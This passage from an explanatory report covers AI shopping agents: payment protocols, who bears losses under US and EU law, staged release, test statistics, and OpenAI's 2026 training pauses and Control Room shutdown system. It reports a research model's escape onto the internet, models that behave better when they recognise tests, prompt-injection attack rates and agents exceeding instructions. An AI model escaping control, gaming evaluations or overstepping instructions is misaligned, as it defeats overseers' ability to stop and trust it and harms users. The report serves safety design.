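| Wrong item | The boots are size 8 | User checks the basket | Details the user overlooks |
| Wrong price | The checkout adds a paid membership | Cap on the amount | Overcharging below the cap |
| False merchant | A copy of a real shop's site takes the money | List of approved merchants | Dishonest sellers on an approved marketplace |
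| Stolen credentials | A thief copies the card number | Single-use token | Theft of the user's whole account |
| Disputed instruction | The user said "find" and the agent bought | Signed record of the instruction | Instructions with two meanings |

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. The instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's systems, and the retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier.

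### Capping the loss in advance

A payment credential can carry its own limits. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, part of the protocol it developed with the payments company Stripe, restricts each token to one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The newer Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* still supports only one-time use. If a shopper's agent is buying $138 boots, a thief who copied the token could spend at most $138 at that shop before the token expired, but could spend far more with the number of a card that has an $8,000 limit.

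A cap on each purchase doesn't limit the total, since an agent that repeated a $149 order 20 times would spend $2,980. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) therefore lets a user's permission restrict the size of each payment, the overall budget, how often the agent may pay, and which merchants and cards it may use, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*. However, the same page defines the maximum payment in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, which looks like dollars. If a developer wrote 20,000 to mean $200 and another company's software read it as dollars, the cap would be $20,000, though a low limit on the card itself would still protect the user.

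A list of approved merchants works well for groceries but badly for bargain hunting, because the cheapest boots may be at a shop the user has never heard of. The agent can ask the user before buying from an unfamiliar shop.

Developers can also require confirmation above a threshold, such as $30. The threshold has to apply to the running total, or an agent could place five $29 orders without asking. Confirmation can also depend on whether a purchase is refundable. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests a rule such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Under that rule, the agent would ask before buying a nonrefundable $25 theatre ticket but could buy a returnable $28 shirt by itself.

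Wagman, who founded Integria AI, argues that requiring approval for every purchase won't last, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time. Approval fatigue is a good reason for agents to ask less often, but only if the other limits work without a person watching.

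### What the payment protocols can prove

When the user is absent, the shop and the bank need another way to know what the user allowed. AP2 uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the signed permission a mandate.

If the user is present, the shop signs the basket and the user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code must control so that a language model can't change what the user sees. The mandate includes a hash of the basket, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents or the price. If the user will be away, they sign limits in advance. The agent later signs a purchase with its own key, and the shop and payment companies check it against those limits.

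Agent Pay, the programme Mastercard launched in April 2025, is getting a similar feature. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced Verifiable Intent, a signed record that Mastercard developed with Google. Under the draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (Mastercard, 2026), software checks the amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays, but not the product's name, brand, colour or size, which are included only for information. A pair of size 8 boots for $138 from an approved shop could therefore pass the checks even if the user had asked for a different size.

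Visa's protocol addresses a different problem, which is that shops can't easily tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. Steele notes that some retailers ban agents altogether. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent signs its requests and the shop verifies the signature. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that the agent also states whether it is seeking product details or making a purchase, and whether its user already has an account with the shop. The protocol can establish that an agent is genuine, but it doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong item.

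| Protocol | How others identify the agent | What it shows about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | Agent's key, vouched for by the user or a trusted provider | The exact basket, or limits set in advance |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Signature checked against Visa's registry | Whether the agent intends to browse or buy |
| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Agent's key, named in the user's signed permission | The exact purchase, or limits set in advance |
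| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | OpenAI's access key, checked by the payment company | A token for one checkout the user approved |

A shop could use more than one of these, for example Visa's to recognise an agent and AP2 to check its mandate. But none of them settles who bears the loss from a mistake. AP2 and Verifiable Intent exclude dispute resolution from their scope. OpenAI's specification leaves refunds and chargebacks (reversals of a card payment after a dispute) to the merchant and its payment company.

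Wagman's example of the remaining problem is a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a fare that no longer includes checked bags. It had permission to make every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. Software could have refused the flights if the signed limits had included the dates, but it could have refused the hotel only if the family had thought to define "near the beach".

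### Who pays in the United States

US law protects people well when a thief uses their card or bank account. The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E cover debit cards and bank transfers. Someone who loses a debit card is liable for up to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, and up to $500 if they take longer. If they don't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the statement that shows them, they can also lose whatever a thief takes after that.

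These limits apply only to *unauthorised* payments, and a mistake by the user's own agent may not count as one. The definition quoted in National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), this means that if a consumer gives an AI agent credentials to make payments, the law presumes that its transfers are authorised, even when it does something the consumer didn't intend.

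It probably wouldn't help the user to object that the definition refers to a person and software isn't one. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that under existing US law an agent can't be held legally responsible, but a court could treat the agent as the user's tool and the payment as the user's own.

A credit card charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, since the agent still looks authorised to the shop. Credit cardholders can still dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. That helps if the shop sends the wrong boots, but it is much less likely to help if the agent ordered the wrong boots and the shop sent them.

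| What happened | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card | User pays $50 at most | User's share depends on how soon they report it |
| The shop sends something the agent didn't order | User can dispute the charge | Regulation E gives no similar right |
| The agent orders the wrong size | Probably the user, unless the shop accepts a return | Probably the user, unless the shop accepts a return |
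| The agent buys after the user said only to search | Probably the user | Probably the user |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent pay a fraudster | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the agent that sent the money had authority to pay, but the fraudster had no authority to take it.

Providers' terms do little to settle who pays when an agent errs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises to preserve existing card protections for "eligible disputes", such as a defective item. Wagman reads OpenAI's terms as leaving delivery and returns to merchants, and finds no clear rule for losses caused by the agent's judgement. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The value of that protection will depend on conditions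 such as which agents it covers and what proof a customer needs.

Kiplinger also passes on advice to give the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. This caps the loss, but a debit card gives the user fewer grounds for a dispute than a credit card. A credit card with a low limit would provide both protections. Anyone who stops using an agent should disconnect it and tell the bank, which may otherwise treat later payments as authorised.

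The law may change. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents with delegated authority to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the standards agency NIST to work on ways to verify that authority. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment.

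### Who pays in the European Union

EU law also separates authorised payments from unauthorised ones. Under the second Payment Services Directive, which a newer regulation is due to replace, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If a card is stolen, the payer normally bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. As in the US, someone who let an agent pay may find it hard to argue that they never consented.

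The directive also makes it harder for an agent to pay without the user. For most online payments, the bank must authenticate the payer with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to a specific amount and payee. Some payments are exempt, including some small ones. Card payments usually use a system called 3-D Secure for this authentication. Worldpay, a payment company, supports the OpenAI and Stripe token, but not with 3-D Secure or exemptions from it. The token may therefore be difficult to use with European cards.

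EU shoppers have a better remedy when an agent buys the wrong boots. The Consumer Rights Directive lets them cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and presumably that includes purchases they delegated to software. They may have to pay for return postage. The right doesn't cover hotel bookings for particular dates or most passenger transport, so it wouldn't help Wagman's family.

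A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software liable without proof of fault. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not purely financial losses such as the price of an unwanted flight.

### How far the comparison with early online shopping holds

Altman credited anti-fraud systems with making people comfortable shopping online, but liability rules also helped. In 1970, long before online shopping, Congress limited a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50. When a thief used a stolen card number online, the card networks' rules usually left the shop with the loss, which gave shops a reason to pay for fraud checks. A nervous shopper could therefore buy online before the technology was secure, because someone else would bear most of the loss.

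The comparison works for stolen credentials, where tokens make agents safer than the web shops of the 1990s, which asked for the actual card number. It doesn't work for errors of judgement. When a thief uses a card, the cardholder gets nothing and nobody claims they wanted the purchase. But if an agent buys the wrong boots, the user still gets a pair of boots, the shop has done nothing wrong, and the bank can't easily distinguish the agent's mistake from a change of mind.

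The agent's provider is often best placed to prevent the mistake, but it is neither the shop nor the bank, so the old rules for dividing losses don't clearly cover it. Wagman suggests deciding in advance who pays, for example by assigning the loss to whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. Card companies did something like this when they introduced chip cards, shifting certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted the technology. But Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the agent protocols will agree on such a rule, because each would prefer that another bear the loss.

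### Would refunds persuade people to delegate?

The most direct survey evidence comes from the marketing firm RTB House. Retail Dive reports that 42% of US millennials would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget if they could return them within seven days, compared with about a third without the right to return them. Offering returns seems to persuade about 13% of those who would otherwise refuse (9 of the remaining 67 percentage points), but a majority of millennials would still refuse.

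Even that modest effect is uncertain. RTB House surveyed just over 1,800 people in four countries. At a guess, a quarter of them were American and about 130 of those were millennials, which would put the margin of error around 42% at eight or nine points, as large as the effect itself. If the same people answered both questions, the comparison would be more reliable than that margin suggests.

Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports on two surveys of 1,000 US consumers each for the logistics company Radial, in December 2025 and January 2026. While 58% were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, only 6% had done so. More than half (53%) would need to approve any purchase first, and 39% would need to be able to review or cancel purchases without penalty. Missing safeguards don't explain the whole gap, because people can be open to ordering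 this way without wanting to, and few had an agent that could buy for them.

These stated preferences can be checked against OpenAI's earlier attempt, Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, which launched in September 2025 and used the protocol with capped, single-use tokens. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* reports that OpenAI decided to close it in March 2026 because of lacklustre performance. Secure payment was not enough to make people use it, and limited choice or habit may explain the failure.

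*Survey* (Russell) reports that, of 2,000 people in the US and UK, 50.8% would hold the AI platform responsible for "unauthorized or erroneous" purchases by AI, 23.2% the retailer or brand, and 18.7% themselves. The question combines theft with honest mistakes, which the law treats very differently. Riskified, the fraud-prevention firm that ran the survey, sells to online merchants, who would welcome a finding that the AI platform should pay. Radial and RTB House also sell services to retailers. None of these surveys observed anyone spending money.

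The results show that fewer than one in five people accept a loss that US law would probably leave with them. Many users may learn about this legal risk only after an agent has made an expensive mistake.

### Whether compensation prevents any mistakes

Unlike most safety measures, a promise of compensation has a value that users can see without understanding how an agent works. It also covers mistakes that nobody predicted. The objection is that a refund only moves the loss to someone else, and the agent is just as likely to buy the wrong item again.

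Whether the objection is right depends on who pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes a bad purchase once in 500 and the average loss after returns is $40, so mistakes cost 8 cents per purchase. A better check would halve the mistakes for 3 cents per purchase. If the provider pays for mistakes, it has a reason to install the check, which saves it 4 cents per purchase. If users pay, the provider gains only if they notice the improvement. If the shop pays, it would benefit from the check but can't install it, because the agent isn't its product. Insuring the provider removes its incentive to install the check, unless the insurer charges careless providers more.

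Compensation can also make users careless. Someone who always gets a refund has less reason to write a clear instruction, and might blame the agent after changing their mind. Money can't make up for some losses, such as a family's only free week of the year. If a guarantee doubled the number of purchases while the error rate stayed the same, it would also double the number of mistakes.

A provider should still make the promise, but design it carefully for these reasons. It could refund every purchase that breaks the user's signed limits, because it can settle the claim at once from the record. It could also refund purchases made when a hidden instruction has hijacked the agent, since the user could hardly have prevented that. For purchases that are within the limits but wrong, it could pay the cost of returning them, up to a yearly maximum, and set the agent to prefer refundable options.

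The provider would still need spending caps to afford the refunds. If a faulty update made a million agents each buy one unwanted $150 pair of boots, the refunds could reach $150 million in an afternoon. A $30 limit on purchases made without confirmation would cap the refunds at $30 million, provided each agent could place only one order.

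## Testing an agent and widening its release in stages

The faulty update in that example was so expensive because a million agents received it on the same afternoon. If the developer had given it to 1,000 of them first, the refunds would have totaled $150,000 even without the $30 limit. Staged release limits how many agents a fault affects before someone has had time to find it. But the developer has to decide in advance what counts as a fault, and be willing to stop the release when one appears.

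### A release plan for an email assistant

The developer should write down the outcomes it will not accept before it sees any test results, because calling a failure minor becomes tempting as the launch date nears. For the email assistant in the permission table, two such outcomes would be sending a message the user hasn't approved and passing anything from the mailbox to a stranger. Misfiling a newsletter would not be on the list, though the developer would still limit how often it happens.

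The tests need to include both ordinary tasks and attacks. One agent might sort a year's mail perfectly and still obey a hidden instruction, while another might resist every attack only because it refuses anything unusual, including real work. A plan for the assistant could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Users and powers | What allows the next stage | What stops or reverses it |
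|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | No users; copies of mailboxes | 30,000 ordinary tasks without an unacceptable outcome, and attack success below a set limit | Any unacceptable outcome |
| Pilot | 1,000 volunteers; read, label and draft | A month without an unacceptable outcome, and other serious mistakes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | Any unacceptable outcome, or three serious mistakes in 10,000 tasks |
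| More users | 100,000 people; same powers | The same results among the new users | Results worse than the pilot's, which send it back to 1,000 users |
| More powers | 1,000 volunteers; may also send routine replies to known contacts | The pilot's conditions again, this time for sent mail | One private message to the wrong person, after which every reply needs approval again |

Under the plan, the developer never adds users and powers in the same step. If the developer did both and mistakes became more common, it could not easily tell whether the cause was harder requests from the new users or the new power. The possible damage would also multiply. With a hundred times as many users and a power that can do ten times the harm, it would be 1,000 times as large.

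For serious mistakes that fall short of unacceptable, the developer needs to set how many will trigger a pause, since a few will happen even when the agent is as good as promised. Suppose the developer pauses the pilot after three or more such mistakes in a batch of 10,000 tasks. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would reach that threshold in about 8% of batches, causing two or three unnecessary pauses in a pilot of 300,000 tasks. This is reasonable, because losing a few days does less harm than putting a faulty agent in 100,000 mailboxes.

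To be able to stop a release in practice, the developer also needs a previous version to go back to, a way to withdraw a permission from every user at once, and someone on duty with the authority to use them. A stage gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts. For example, a business that has let the assistant answer customers for six months may no longer employ anyone to answer them.

### What a clean test can prove

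Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any large test with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same limit as the full calculation, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

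The last column below shows what these rates would mean for someone who delegates ten tasks a day if the agent failed as often as the bound allows, though it may well fail less often.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 31% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 4% |

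Even with a failure rate of 0.1% per task, an agent that does ten tasks a day has about a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97). A misfiled newsletter is tolerable but a leaked medical letter is not, so each kind of failure needs its own threshold.

A single failure raises the number of runs required. After one failure in 30,000 runs, the developer can show only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in 10,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure.

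After a failed test, developers usually fix the fault and test again. This is sensible, but a pass is weaker evidence if they count only the last attempt. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing a 300-run test without a failure. If a developer tried ten slightly different versions, all equally bad, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. Using fresh tasks for each attempt doesn't remove this problem, so the developer also has to count the attempts and set a stricter standard for the tenth than for the first.

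Published safety reports sometimes rely on far fewer runs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the successor to Operator, which could also use a command line and connect to a user's files. The agent passed all eight tests in which it might have shared sensitive data by mistake, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 31%. It also passed all ten manual tests involving high-stakes decisions based on sensitive personal data, which gives an upper bound of 26%. So few tests can't show that a fault is rare, though they can reveal a glaring one.

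### When tests differ from real use

All these bounds assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of what users will ask. Suppose 2% of real requests are of a kind the testers never thought of, such as a chain of forwarded messages in two languages, and the agent fails at half of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1%, however many tests it has passed on other kinds of requests.

Before launching Operator, OpenAI tested it on 100 requests resembling those it expected users to make. That is about all a developer can do before it has users, but the results reflected OpenAI's expectations as well as the agent's performance. Repeating tests can also mislead, because running 30 tasks ten times each produces 300 results but covers only 30 situations. In VentureBeat's August survey, most of the companies that test their agents had seen one pass the tests and then fail in front of customers.

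Another problem is that a model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test. Bengio and colleagues call for evaluations that still work on such models, since the models may understate their abilities or conceal misalignment. If a model recognised 80% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, 300 clean runs would count as only 60, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1% to about 5%. If it recognised every test, the runs would provide no evidence about its behaviour in real work. Nobody knows what share of tests a given model recognises, so a developer can't simply correct for it. The effect is probably smaller for honest mistakes, since an agent that confuses two people called Maria is likely to do so whether or not it recognises a test.

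Realistic tests help with both problems. OpenAI now replays records of its own staff's work with Codex to see how a new model would have behaved, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development"). It also assesses how easy a model is to monitor, reasoning that a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to cheat. A developer of consumer agents could replay tasks from pilot users who have agreed to it, though a replay shows only what the agent would have tried, not how a shop or someone it wrote to would have responded.

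### How three browser agents reached the public

OpenAI and Anthropic both released browser agents in stages in 2025, and their published reports show how far real launches resemble the plan above.

| | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Claude for Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| First users | US subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan |
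| Refused or blocked | Banking transactions, share trading | Account transfers, gambling, regulated goods | Sites in high-risk categories, such as financial services |
| Had to ask first | Before purchases and emails, for example | Before purchases and emails, for example | Before purchases, publishing and sharing personal data |
| A result at launch | Asked in 92% of cases where it should have | Asked in 91% | 11.2% of test attacks succeeded with safeguards on |

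OpenAI planned to watch a "small set of users" of Operator closely and widen access slowly as it learned. It had reason to be cautious, because Operator made five serious mistakes in the 100-task test, including a medication reminder with the wrong date. Five in 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In a separate test of 607 risky tasks, the finished product failed to ask for confirmation about one time in twelve. On email sites, OpenAI made Operator pause whenever the user looked away from the page, a safeguard it calls watch mode. However, in its safety report, OpenAI set no figure that Operator had to reach before it widened access.

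OpenAI did handle two smaller changes separately. In March 2025, it let selected developers use Operator's model outside a browser, after having testers look for the risks this would add. In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model inside Operator with a newer one and published an addendum on its safety. Developers should test a new model even if nothing else about the product changes, because the old results describe a different agent.

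When OpenAI moved from Operator to ChatGPT agent, less than six months after Operator's launch, it expanded the agent's audience and abilities at the same time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* reports that the new agent went to subscribers on three paid plans, and OpenAI named "broader user reach and terminal access" as new risks. To compensate, the company turned off ChatGPT's memory and limited what the command line could download, though it could relax both restrictions later.

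The wider release was also less cautious than its predecessor on one measure. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while the latest version of Operator had refused 98%. A rule against widening a release when any safety result gets worse would have delayed the launch, or at least forced someone to justify the drop. A partial justification is that the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in another test, though OpenAI didn't say how many transactions the test included.

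Anthropic started its Claude for Chrome pilot with a smaller group and a worse test result. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that safeguards roughly halved the success rate of test attacks, to 11.2%, and that users could grant or revoke the agent's access to each site. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* adds that the agent was blocked from sites with pirated content. Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. The figure was for a mode in which the agent acted without asking permission, which Anthropic advised against using. That weakens the criticism but doesn't answer it, because people often approve requests without reading them.

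When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, the attack success rate in a newer test was about 1%. By the time Anthropic published *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, none of the attacks from the pilot's original test worked on its newest models. Anthropic was right to get better results before each expansion, although blocking every attack in an old test is weak evidence that the models can resist new ones. Anthropic also loosened a control by making automatic approval the default in one of the extension's panels, where software instead of the user now screens the agent's actions. This gives the agent a new power, so Anthropic needs separate evidence that it is safe.

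### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its newest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber danger in the company's preparedness framework.

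The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation and followed a research model's limited escape onto the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after a person already knew that something was wrong.

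OpenAI has since built a faster switch. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) ("OpenAI deploys 'Control Room' control system") explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model finds a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
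3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. That is the right default for a safety switch, since an agent could otherwise escape control by disabling it.

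A 35-second switch would have saved two and a half hours on 20 September only if someone had pressed it sooner. OpenAI's guidelines from later that month recommend pausing a job automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule might not have helped either, because someone was looking at the alert within minutes. Stopping the job before investigating is safer, and OpenAI now does this whenever its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

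Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate shutdown arrangements for its public products. Developers of everyday agents also need a shutdown switch, but it can't be their main protection. An agent can do damage before anyone stops it, as the one at PocketOS did when it deleted a database in nine seconds. Stopping an agent halfway through a holiday booking may leave the user with flights and no hotel, so a good switch also shows what the agent has already done.

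### Safety reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that examines both the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

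Use by staff involves fewer people than a public release, but it gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which the company describes as a major change in risk. Before staff use begins, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions. During staff use, it monitors all use of its frontier models, and employees who use Codex must normally have an automatic check on risky actions. Before a public release, it reviews the alerts from staff use again and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers.

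OpenAI wants to base these decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use them. For an email assistant, the developer might claim that no message from a stranger can make the assistant send mail. The evidence would be a proxy that holds every outgoing message until the user approves it, and the results of attempts to bypass the proxy. The developer would also have to account for users who approve messages without reading them.

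OpenAI writes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training") reports that several senior managers should review each document and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

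A veto is stronger than the role of the Safety Advisory Group in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. In both cases, though, the reviewers work for the company that wants to proceed, and the company can rewrite its rules. When Operator launched, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The current framework allows OpenAI to release a model with High capability if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, and released it with stronger safeguards. The old rule scored risk after safeguards and the new one scores capability, so the levels aren't directly comparable, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI improved its protections or lowered its standards.

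Independent testers could help settle such questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

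### What developers must report, and what is only advice

The law requires developers to report some failures, but the rules written for AI mostly concern disasters:

| Rule or document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Duty for developers of the most powerful models | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
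| EU AI Act | Duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Duty for organisations that control personal data | Report a breach within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Advice | Identify, measure and manage risks throughout a system's life |
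| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Advice | Limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable, test it and release it gradually |

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable chance of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A wiped mailbox or a misdirected bank transfer falls far below that threshold. For most users of everyday agents, the older data protection law matters more, because it applies when a company's agent leaks a customer's details, even if nobody is physically hurt.

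NIST, the US standards agency, began a programme on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Its documents and Singapore's framework are not binding by themselves, but a customer can write them into a contract. Bengio and colleagues describe the *Singapore Consensus* as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, although its companion report's principles include testing before deployment and monitoring during use. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so part of the problem is a lack of incentives to use them.

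METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies' own commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the protections are ready. OpenAI lets any employee nominate an incident for publication, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards even when they cause no harm, but discloses them only where it considers that possible and appropriate. The public therefore has to trust its judgement about what to leave out.

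Developers should also report near misses, which are often the earliest sign that a stage has gone wrong. The OECD's monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has done harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) classed the warnings about ChatGPT agent as a hazard because nobody had reported harm. A developer that recorded only incidents would miss, for example, a message that an agent tried to send to a stranger but the proxy blocked.

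### Learning from users, and who bears the cost

Altman argues for releasing early so that developers can learn while the stakes are low, and a simple calculation supports part of his argument. A thousand pilot users who each give an agent ten tasks a day produce 30,000 tasks in three days, and those tasks are more varied than any a test team would invent. They are weaker evidence than 30,000 test runs in one respect, because the developer may not notice every failure. If it notices only half, 30,000 tasks with no observed failures provide only as much evidence as 15,000 test runs with no failures.

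Developers also learn from real failures during a pilot. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a month-long pilot with 300,000 tasks would produce about 30 failures. If each cost a volunteer at most $200, the developer could refund them all for $6,000. But if an agent sent a stranger a letter the volunteer's sister had written, the harm would fall on the sister, who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July, although nobody had instructed the agents to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

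The objection about outsiders is therefore a good argument against piloting some powers early, but not against pilots in general. An assistant that only reads and drafts can do little harm to outsiders if its web access is narrow. Developers should add the power to contact other people last, and harm to an outsider should stop a release stage just as harm to a user would. Outsiders also need a way to report harm, since someone who receives a strange email from an agent can't use the product's feedback button.

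Competition makes it harder to keep to such a plan. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's November proposal, reports that the company described its pause as costly and argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with staff, though rivals may be hard to persuade. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had nonetheless delayed Operator over worries about prompt injection, even though Anthropic already had an agent on the market. But both of OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed a failure, so they don't show that a company will wait when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Publishing the conditions for each stage beforehand would at least let customers see when a developer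 had skipped one.

Early success can mislead the developer as well as the users. At Operator's error rates, a pilot with confirmations might show one serious error in 200 tasks where the agent alone would make ten. A developer who saw only the pilot's record might remove the confirmations as unnecessary, and the other nine errors would return. Before dropping an approval prompt, the developer should count how often users corrected the agent at that point. A low count may mean that the agent is reliable or that users have stopped reading the prompts. An independent check of a random sample of approved actions can show which.
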